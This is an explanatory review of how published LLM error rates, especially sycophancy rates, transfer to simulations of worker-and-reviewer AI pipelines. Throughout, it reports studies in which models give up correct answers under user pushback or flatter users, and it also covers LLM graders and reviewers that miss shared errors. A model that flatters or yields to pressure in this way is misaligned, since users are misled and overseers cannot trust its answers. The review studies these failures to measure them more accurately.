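An informed user soon notices when a chatbot flatters most of the time, and stops trusting it. When the chatbot may invent facts, the increase is therefore significant at 50%, the bottom of the cited range, but not at 60% or 70%. The claim that informed users remain at risk from such a chatbot is better supported if π is 15% or 26% than if it is 58%. With a chatbot that sticks to true facts, 26% is within the range where the researchers found an effect, while 14.7% lies between a value where they did not find one and a value where they did. An order-of-magnitude estimate of π is enough to draw conclusions about the trusting user,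 but not about the informed one.

### The wording of the challenge

Even for a fixed model and definition of sycophancy, the rate depends on how researchers phrase the challenge. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval's templates, the fixed sentences that hold each question and rebuttal. They focused on SycEval's finding that models changed their answers more often when the objection came in advance (61.75% in mathematics) than when it came afterwards (56.52%).

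The templates differed in whether they named an answer, as well as in timing. An objection that comes before the model has answered has to name another answer, because there is nothing yet to dispute. The two weakest objections that came afterwards only told the model that it was wrong and asked whether it was sure. Gupta and colleagues therefore added an objection that comes afterwards and names an answer. They then measured the follow rate, the share of final answers that match what the user asserted. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

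| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting in advance, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate everywhere, and in three of the five comparisons timing had the opposite effect to the one SycEval found. The most convincing evidence that naming is responsible comes from Llama-3.1-8B's free answers, which used SycEval's own questions and templates. There, naming added 49.5 points for the weakest objection and 47.5 for the next. For the two strongest objections, which already name an answer in the original templates, the difference was only a few points and not significant.

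This matters for π because the simulated user always states their opinion. The versions that name an answer are therefore closer to the simulation, but SycEval's 58% averages over both kinds. On multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer 29.3% of the time when the objection named no alternative and 59.2% of the time when it named one. Either number is a valid harmful-change rate for this model.

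Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction unrelated to sycophancy, the request for a concise answer at the end of SycEval's rebuttals. When they put it, unchanged, in the original question instead, the follow rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 5.1 points. Most of the drop came from the model abandoning fewer of its correct answers (42.8%, down from 54.7%). The follow rate of Qwen3-4B rose by only 0.7 points, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points in either direction.

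In a multiple-choice version, the instruction was to reply with a single letter. Moving that instruction to the question changed the rate at which models gave up correct answers, raising it by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowering it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 36 questions, the instruction's wording changed slightly along with its position, and the difference between the two models is no longer significant after correcting for all 41 comparisons in the paper.

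The audit covers only small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so it can't show how far ChatGPT's or Gemini's rate would have moved. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to correct SycEval's numbers. They show that a sentence few readers would think to ask about can change a published rate by several points, and that naming an answer can change it by tens of points.

### When the grader is wrong

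Everything so far assumes that the grader labels the answers correctly. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for SycEval's protocol. The study put 400 of SycEval's questions to a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, challenged its answers, and had two graders label the same replies to the strongest rebuttal. GPT-4o labelled 93 of the 400 replies (23.2%) as sycophantic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 40 (10.0%). Only 29 replies were labelled sycophantic by both graders.

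Pulipaka and colleagues then used their own automated judge, which assesses the whole exchange instead of grading each answer separately. It cleared 20 of the 40 replies on Gemini's list, and the researchers read those 20 themselves. In nine, the model had corrected a real mistake. In the other 11, it had kept a correct position, but Gemini had marked the reply wrong because its phrasing or format differed from the reference answer. The researchers were promoting a rival benchmark, so they had an interest in finding fault. But if their reading is right, more than a quarter of the replies on Gemini's list are grading errors, and GPT-4o, which SycEval used, probably did worse.

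Sensitivity and specificity are the standard measures of a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real errors the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. Suppose a model errs in 2% of its outputs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and the grader flags 16 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 acceptable outputs, which is 49. The published error rate is therefore 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

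Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The same grader can also make a rate look too low.

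| True rate | Published rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

Most of a grader's mistakes are false alarms when errors are rare and missed errors when they are common. A researcher who uses a low error rate measured on a capable model should therefore worry most about the grader's specificity. A small change in specificity also changes the corrected rate a lot. With an observed rate of 6.5%, the formula gives 0.7% if the specificity is 94% and 3.3% if it is 96%. Telling these two specificities apart requires checking the grader on many hundreds of acceptable outputs.

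Grader error distorts comparisons less than absolute rates. If the grader is equally accurate for two designs, true rates of 10% and 20% appear as 12.5% and 20%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 but keeps its direction. Gupta and colleagues rely on this when they compare free answers. Four people labelled 48 of those answers, and where the automated grader disagreed with the majority, it nearly always marked a correct answer as incorrect, about equally often in each version of the prompt. Such a bias has little effect on a comparison between prompts, but it carries over in full to a simulation that uses one of the rates as a parameter.

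Grader error affects SycEval more than this simple calculation suggests, because each result depends on two labels, one before the rebuttal and one after. Suppose the grader labels 95% of answers correctly and its mistakes are independent. For an answer that never changed, the two labels will differ 9.5% of the time, and the reply will count as sycophantic. A grader that makes the same mistake both times causes fewer of these false changes. Fanous and colleagues recognised the problem and compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones, but they had only 20 human labels for each subject, from one mathematics undergraduate and one doctor. Even if all 20 had matched, the grader's accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 87%. By the same calculation, about 23% of unchanged answers would then look like changes.

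## Can a rate measured on one model and task be used for another?

Even a carefully defined and correctly graded rate describes one model doing one kind of task under one set of instructions. Recent measurements of sycophancy show that changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, and that the same change can raise the rate in one model and lower it in another. A researcher can correct for a different mix of tasks if nothing else differs, but a rate borrowed from another model usually supports only a wide range of estimates.

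### The same challenge put to different models

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, challenged three small open models on multiple-choice science questions. After a correct answer, the user said it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure, without suggesting another answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answer on 38.6% of the questions, Mistral-7B on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. The average, 16.7%, is far from all three rates.

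The percentages are shares of the questions each model demonstrably knew. A question counted only if the model still found the right option in several checks where the researchers swapped the options' letters or texts. Gemma gave in on only 12 of roughly 1,500 questions, too few for Chen and colleagues to study how giving in happens inside the model. Its rate is still quite precise because it is based on all of those questions, and the 95% range is about 0.5% to 1.4%.

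Current frontier models differ just as much. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), eleven of them judged whether the actions in 240 short first-person accounts were morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed each conversation with an added line from the user, and again without it. In one version of the line, the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict. In another, the user said only that the answer didn't seem right. The table gives the rate of changed verdicts with the line minus the rate without it, in percentage points, to remove changes that would have happened anyway.

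| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Neither line moved Claude Opus 5. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the ranking under stated opinions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking under bare disputes (an average correlation of −0.01), so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. Chen and colleagues offer a possible reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) that most influenced whether the model gave in, and only four of the top ten were the same for a stated opinion and a bare challenge. Nobody has shown that this also holds in the much larger commercial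 models.

The table also shows why a rate for an older version is a poor guide to its successor. A stated opinion sways Claude Sonnet 5 much more than Sonnet 4.6, while a dispute sways it much less. Using Sonnet 4.6's 2.9 points for Sonnet 5 would have underestimated the effect of a stated opinion by a factor of nearly nine.

### The same model under other conditions

In Huang and Zhang's replays, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict 2 times in 24,000. In the ten-turn conversations of the FIGS benchmark, Pulipaka and colleagues found sycophancy from the same model in 27.4% of cases. Both numbers can be right because the tests differ. Huang and Zhang added a single line and checked whether a one-word verdict changed. In FIGS, a simulated user presses the model over five messages, and the judge also counts undeserved praise and one-sided advice. Pulipaka and colleagues also made the conversations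 difficult on purpose by writing two versions of each scenario and preferring the one on which another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed. Neither figure is therefore an estimate of how often Astra flatters people in ordinary use.

Failure rates for the eight models in FIGS ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) under a plain system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When the system prompt told the models to put accuracy first, Astra fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini from 64.4% to 7.4%, but Kimi K3 still failed in 22.3% of conversations. Repeating a run under the same conditions changed the rates by only 3 to 5 points, too little to explain the drops for Astra and Gemini. A company that borrows a rate without checking the system prompt could therefore be wrong by a factor of about nine, even for the same model.

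The task affects these rates as much as the prompt does. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, reports a sycophancy rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 72.1% on pathology images and 0.9% on a test of social stereotypes. In Huang and Zhang's study, the "fairly confident" user moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic problems, compared with 13.1 on the moral accounts. On the items where GPT-5 mini was least certain, the effect was instead 61 points smaller on arithmetic than on the moral accounts.

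Developers also surround models with scaffolds, software that splits up a task, calls the model several times or gives it tools. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some effects on individual models were much larger. On identical sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and asks for an independent replication. Gupta and colleagues had found a similar split between two small models when they moved a formatting instruction. Subtracting seven points to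 correct for the scaffold would have moved Llama 4's estimated score on the sycophancy questions in the wrong direction.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, uses "scaffolding" to mean only extra turns of conversation, without any tools. Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" and telling the model to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of the verdicts, and contradicting the model changed 15.5% to 34%. These ranges are plausible given the other results, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. On average, contradiction changed 19.4% of verdicts from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported loss is 6.3 points. Until someone explains the difference, the numbers are good enough for a rough range but not for a parameter.

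### How quickly published rates age

A researcher who wants a rate for a current model will mostly find rates for older ones. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how long after the release of the newest model it names a medical study is published. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Among randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of models still under development were no further behind than other studies of such models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, although only 22 trials tested models still under development.

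*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate LLMs, found the same problem in other fields. The typical paper was 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time of testing, as measured by Epoch AI's index of model capability. The audit also found that only 21.2% of full articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. Without that detail, readers can't tell which of two quite different systems a rate applies to. In Huang and Zhang's study, for instance, Astra ran with reasoning on, while nine of the other ten models ran with very little or none.

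A paper's publication date can also mislead. Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, but their three models are from 2024. Age alone doesn't make a rate wrong, though. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 records and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication, but it cautions against concluding that such evidence is obsolete. If the invoice company still runs the 2024 model that a paper tested, a rate from 2024 is more useful to it than a rate measured last week on the model's successor.

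### When only the mix of tasks differs

Suppose a paper tested the company's own worker, with the company's instructions and grader, and found errors on 2% of easy invoices and 12% of hard ones. The numbers are invented. Of the paper's invoices, 80% were easy, so the overall error rate was 4%.

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 12% = 4%

At the company only 20% are easy. The same two rates then give a much higher total.

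0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 12% = 10%

Copying the paper's 4% would be a mistake even though the model behaves identically in both places, because the company has a different mix of invoices. The company can correct for this by weighting the paper's error rate for each type of invoice by that type's share of its own invoices. This works only if the paper reports rates by type, its tests covered every type the company has, and the paper and the company define "hard" the same way.

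The mix of clear-cut and divided accounts can make a large difference for real models. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. A confident opposing opinion then moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on the accounts where it had always given the same verdict, and by 91.7 points on the ten accounts where its verdicts had been most divided. The average was 25.5 points because most accounts were clear-cut. If a service's questions were half of each kind, the expected effect on the same model would be about 55 points, although the 91.7 figure rests on only ten accounts.

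The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such a calculation is valid, a problem they call transportability. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every place where the two settings might differ. Where there is no mark, the researcher assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. Reweighting by task type works if none of the marked differences can affect the outcome among tasks of the same type. For the invoices, this means a hard invoice must have the same 12% chance of an error in the paper as at the company.

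A new model usually breaks this assumption because it changes how an invoice leads to a right or wrong answer. The difference between models then affects the outcome directly, and reweighting by type of invoice can't remove it. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 read the same accounts with the same opposing opinion, one moved by 17.5 points on its clear-cut cases and the other didn't move on any. Types such as "hard" may also have to be redefined for each model. Huang and Zhang found that models mostly lean the same way on the same accounts, but that the accounts on which one model wavers overlap only weakly with those on which another does.

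An error rate transfers most reliably when the model version, instructions, scaffold and grader are all the same and the company knows its own mix of tasks. The passage of time is a smaller concern but still worth checking. When Huang and Zhang sent the same prompts again a month later, only 2 of 41 comparisons showed a clear change, about as many as expected by chance. But in one set of conversations with Gemini 3.5 Flash, resending identical prompts shifted the result by 29 points, and they had to collect those data again.

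### A range for a setting nobody has measured

The company often has several published rates, but none for its own setting. Suppose five studies of automated reviewers, each with a different model and task, found that the reviewer missed 15%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 45% of errors. The average is 30%, which is the figure in the company's simulation. To estimate how far its own reviewer's rate could be from 30%, the company needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the rate in a new setting.

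Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, but on the original scale the method below would give a range from −4% to 64%. It is better to calculate on the log-odds scale, where a rate *p* becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The five rates become −1.73, −1.10, −0.85, −0.62 and −0.20. Their mean is −0.90, which corresponds to 29%, and their standard deviation *s* is 0.57. With five studies, the multiplier for a 95% range is 2.78, from the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom.

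range for the average = mean ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1/5)

range for a new setting = mean ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5)

In percentages, the average lies between about 17% and 45%, and the rate in a new setting lies between about 7% and 70%. The second range is wider because the extra 1 under the root accounts for variation between settings. If the worker gets 20% of items wrong, between 1.3% and 14% of items reach the user with errors, a range that the simulation's single figure of 6% did not show.

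With hundreds of studies and the same spread, the range for the average rate would become very narrow. The range for a new setting would narrow only to about 12% to 55%, because reviewers really do differ that much. People who quote the range for the average as if it applied to a new setting will be far too confident.

The calculation treats the five rates as exact. If the studies were small, part of the spread between the rates is sampling error, and the true range is somewhat narrower. A proper meta-analysis separates sampling error from real differences. The more important assumption is that the company's setting resembles the five studied settings as closely as they resemble one another. If all five studies tested models from 2024 and the company uses one from 2026, the range could miss the true rate. The range may also be too wide to be useful. The same formula applied to Chen and colleagues'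 rates of 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% gives a range from below 0.001% to above 99.9%, which is practically no help in predicting the rate for a fourth model.

### Carrying the range through a simulation

A simulation that uses only the average hides all this. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis, a method from health economics, avoids the problem. The lines below apply it by drawing the reviewer's miss rate from the distribution behind the prediction interval and the worker's error rate uniformly from between 10% and 30%.

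```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n = 1_000_000
log_odds = -0.900 + 0.626 * rng.standard_t(4, n)
miss = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-log_odds))
error = rng.uniform(0.10, 0.30, n)
print(np.percentile(error * miss, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

Here 0.626 is *s* multiplied by √(1 + 1/5). The program prints about 0.012 and 0.16, so 95% of the draws give between 1.2% and 16% wrong items. With the worker fixed at 20%, the range was 1.3% to 14%. Uncertainty about the worker adds little to the range, so the company should use its first live test on the reviewer. Combining the most favourable values of both parameters, and then the least favourable, would have given a wider range, 0.7% to 21%, because it assumes that both are extreme at once.

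These lines multiply the two rates directly. A longer simulation, with retries and a human who takes over, has to run many invoices for each draw and keep the drawn rates fixed for all of them. If the program draws a new miss rate for every invoice, high and low values cancel out within each run. The result then settles slightly above 6%, with a narrow range that makes it look more certain than it is.

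Drawing the two rates independently can also be wrong. Blurred scans would probably make the worker err more and the reviewer miss more, so the two rates would tend to be high together. Independent draws therefore make the worst outcomes look rarer than they are. If no study measured both rates in the same settings, the company can at least run the program with and without a link between them and see whether its decision changes.

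### The value at which the conclusion reverses

If the company only has to choose between adding the reviewer and buying the more expensive worker, whose simulated error rate is 10%, it doesn't need the exact share of wrong items. It only needs to know whether the reviewer's miss rate is below the break-even value, also called the reversal point. The ordinary worker's error rate is 20%, so adding the reviewer is better if 20% × miss rate is below 10%, which means the reviewer misses fewer than half of the errors. Under the distribution above, the chance of a higher miss rate is about 11%. The simulation results therefore support adding the reviewer, with a moderate risk that this is the wrong choice.

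In this case a formula gives the answer. In a more complicated simulation, the researcher runs both designs at a series of values and looks for the point where the difference between them changes sign. Using the same random numbers for both designs makes that point easier to find, because chance then affects them alike.

The reversal point shifts with the other parameters, so several small corrections can add up. In the company's invented live test, the ordinary worker got 26 items per 100 wrong and the reviewer missed 11 of them, a miss rate of about 42%. The next table starts from the simulation's original numbers and replaces them with the live ones.

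| Numbers replaced with live values | Worker and reviewer | Expensive worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 10% |
| Worker's error rate (26%) | 7.8% | 10% |
| Reviewer's miss rate (42%) | 8.5% | 10% |
| Expensive worker's error rate (9%) | 6.0% | 9% |
| All three | 11.0% | 9% |

No single correction changes the ranking, but all three together reverse it. An analyst who varied one parameter at a time within these limits would have called the choice robust. The usual remedy is to vary several parameters at once and mark which option is better for each combination. Here, the reviewer is better if its miss rate is lower than the expensive worker's error rate divided by the ordinary worker's. With live values, that ratio is 35% and the reviewer's miss rate is 42%, so the expensive worker is better.

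### Behaviour that isn't in the program

None of these methods can detect a structural error, such as a behaviour the program leaves out. Suppose the company's worker improves and gets only 5% of items wrong. The simulated reviewer never spoils a correct item, so the share of wrong items stays between 0% and 5% whatever its miss rate.

Now suppose that the real reviewer also queries 20% of the correct items, and that the worker, like the models that give in to a bare challenge, changes its correct figure in 40% of those cases. Out of 100 items, 95 were correct. The reviewer queries 19 of these, and the worker makes between 7 and 8 of them wrong. Together with the errors that the reviewer misses, about 9% of items end up wrong, nearly twice as many as without a reviewer. The sweep couldn't have revealed this because the program had no parameter for the behaviour, which amounts to fixing its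 rate at zero. Once somebody notices the behaviour and adds it, a sweep can show how much it matters.

Finding the cause of a measured effect usually requires inspecting what passes between the parts of the real system. Gringras traced much of map-reduce's effect to the step that splits up a question. Markers for multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to that step, but in at most five of the inputs at any later position, so the model was mostly answering an open question without seeing the options. Switching between open and multiple-choice formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on the benchmarks where format mattered. A simulation that represented the scaffold as a fixed loss of 7.3 points could have matched the average exactly, but it could not have predicted what happens when a developer puts the options back.

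## Does a correct error rate per step give a correct result for the whole run?

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to finish a task and gets 10% of its steps wrong. A researcher has measured that rate on the right model and the right tasks, with an accurate grader. The usual way to get from steps to whole runs is to multiply. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

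chance of an error-free run = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how much small improvements can matter. With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.1%, this rises to about 693 steps. They assume that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and their own experiments show that real models behave differently.

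Ten steps with a 10% error rate each produce one error per run on average, even when the errors depend on each other. But if the errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs have no errors. A simulation that multiplies the rates can therefore get the average number of errors right but the number of failed runs wrong, which is a structural error.

### Some tasks are harder than others

Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 20% of the steps wrong on the other half. The average is still 10% per step. Over 10 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones (0.8¹⁰) without error, so 55% of runs are error-free, not the 35% calculated from the average rate (0.9¹⁰). The gap grows with longer runs. At 50 steps, the same calculation gives 0.5%, but the true share is 50% because the easy tasks never fail.

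Differences between the steps of a single task matter much less. If every task has five steps that never go wrong and five that go wrong 20% of the time, 33% of runs have no errors, slightly fewer than the formula gives.

Positively correlated errors make the number of errors vary more from run to run, so more runs have many errors, but more also have none. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, correctly notes the greater variation but wrongly concludes that clean runs become rarer than the formula predicts. The upper limit it derives for the share of clean runs is 23% in the example above, where the true share is 55%.

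Wan, Nourian and colleagues at Postman, a company that makes tools for software interfaces, tested the formula on real models in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026). Their benchmark gives agents single subtasks in simulated web services, or chains of up to 20 subtasks that build on each other. The 19 models passed 92.9% of the single subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates for each model in each simulated world predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. These figures leave out two worlds in which no model ever completed the full chain. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%.

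Part of the gap comes from the grading. To pass a chain, an agent needs the right final answer and final state, but earlier results have to be right only if later steps depend on them. Successful runs typically made 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so they didn't carry out every subtask separately. On a rough calculation, independent errors would also give 74% if only about a third of the subtasks counted. Another explanation from Wan and colleagues is that a model that does well on the early part of a world tends to do well on the rest. Their data don't show how much each explanation contributes, so the gap of 33 percentage points doesn't measure correlation. Either way, a simulation that multiplied 20 pass rates would have been badly wrong.

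The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds, which accounted for 169 of the 219 failed runs. In the other seven, about 92% of runs succeeded. A simulation calibrated to the average success rate of 74.4% would not describe any of the nine worlds well.

### The worker and the reviewer find the same items hard

Multiplying the invoice company's average rates, 20% for the worker and 30% for the reviewer, gave 6% wrong items. Suppose half the invoices are hard. The worker errs on 35% of the hard invoices and 5% of the easy ones, and the reviewer misses 50% of the errors on hard invoices and 10% on easy ones. The averages are still 20% and 30%.

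| Out of 100 invoices | Worker's errors | Errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard | 17.5 | 8.75 |
| 50 easy | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

The worker makes most of its errors on hard invoices, where the reviewer is weakest, so the reviewer misses 45% of the errors it meets. Multiplying the worker's 20% error rate by 45% correctly gives 9% of items reaching the user wrong. A researcher who tested the reviewer on the worker's own mistakes would find this 45% miss rate, but one who planted equal numbers of errors in hard and easy invoices would find 30%. Both could publish their result as "the reviewer's miss rate".

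The problem gets worse with each added check. With a second reviewer like the first, calculating from the averages gives 1.8% wrong items, but the true figure is 4.4%, even if the two reviewers' misses are independent among invoices of the same difficulty.

Some designs run the same model several times and take a majority vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates the reliability of such a system by assuming that errors are independent, on the grounds that the runs use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, though it also analyses what happens when this assumption is relaxed. If each of five runs errs independently on 20% of items, three or more are wrong on only 5.8% of items. But if every run gets the same 20% wrong, the vote is also wrong on 20%. A new seed changes the random choices made in generating text, but not the model's knowledge. Voting helps only with errors that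 vary between runs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly distinguishes these idiosyncratic errors from systematic ones, such as gaps in knowledge, which recur in every sample.

Using a different model as the reviewer is more promising, but different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

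| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both the worker and the reviewer with better models could therefore reduce the errors of each while making the remaining errors harder to catch. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in LLM graders, which overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given.

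The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so a simulation can't use it as a miss rate. Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the worker's. Suppose it also gets half of the worker's failed questions wrong. It then misses 30% of the worker's errors if the two models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, and 17% if they match only by chance. The company would still have to measure how many of the worker's failed questions the reviewer also gets wrong, and check whether results from multiple-choice tests apply to copying figures from invoices.

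Kim and colleagues also compared independent rankings with real LLM rankings in a simulated job market where each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen LLM to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some agreement between employers is justified, since good recruiters would also reject the same unsuitable applicants. A formula that assumes independence leaves out all agreement, whether justified or not.

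### An early mistake can cause later ones

In the examples so far, the errors cluster because some items are hard. They can also cluster because one error leads to another. Suppose all tasks are equally difficult, and the agent errs on 5% of steps until its first mistake and on 30% of steps after it. Over ten steps, the average error rate is again 10%, but the share of clean runs is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Later mistakes don't affect whether a run is clean, but they raise the average rate that a researcher would put into the formula.

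*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of an early mistake by deliberately introducing one. Seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, answered requests using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Each model worked on the same tasks with and without the mistake. To introduce it, the test software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The agent then saw the result of the altered call and continued.

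Over 1,085 pairs of runs, interference raised the share of wrong final results from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agent succeeded without interference in 516 pairs, but failed with it in 286 of them. In 157 of those failures, it never repeated the call with the correct argument. The success rate fell by between 25 and 36 points for five models, and hardly at all for Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's small drop wasn't due to robustness, since it was already wrong 95% of the time and hardly ever executed a tool call that could be altered.

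Because the pairs differ only in the altered argument, they are stronger evidence of cause and effect than ordinary logs. The size of the effect depends on the test software, which didn't show the agents what arguments the tools required and ended a run if the model wrote an answer too early. It also depends on the grader. Gurram used a program that checked the calls and the reported values. When three LLM judges graded the same pairs, the increase was only 2.5 points, but they were given a description of each task instead of the correct answer.

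A wrong final answer can result from one mistake carried to the end or from several, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them on every turn to look up one word and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have left 86% of runs without a mistake after 15 turns.

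Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters did well with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A simulation of a current reasoning model therefore shouldn't include self-conditioning by default, but the study tested only one arithmetic task, and such models may still show the effect on other tasks.

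It is hard to tell from ordinary logs whether an agent got worse after an error or had met a hard task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with GPT-4 as a programmer, in which 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Wang and colleagues warn that task difficulty may explain part of such differences. The cause matters when the company decides how to handle errors, because restarting with an empty history helps an agent that was misled by its own mistakes but doesn't make a hard invoice easier.

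### Mistakes that the agent corrects

Recovery has the opposite effect on the final result. If the agent errs on 10% of steps but later repairs 70% of those errors, a lasting error remains on only 3% of steps. Then 74% of 10-step runs end correctly (0.97¹⁰), although only 35% are free of errors (0.9¹⁰). The share of error-free runs therefore underestimates how many users get a correct result.

Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. A contaminated run can recover and become clean again. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that share rises to about 60%. The parameters are made up, but the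 example shows that the recovery rate can matter as much as the error rate.

There is much less evidence about real recovery rates. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures can't be used as a recovery rate in a simulation, because a sample of failed runs excludes every run that recovered completely. Another limitation is that an LLM did the annotation. Gurram calls recovery rare, but 230 of the 516 runs that would otherwise have succeeded still ended correctly after the interference. A simulation that treated every early mistake as fatal would have been wrong about nearly half of these runs.

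### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the compounding formula to agents in general. The research organisation METR had tested models on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and recorded how long people take over each one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, an agent has a half-life *h*, like a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

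success rate = (1/2)^(*t* / *h*)

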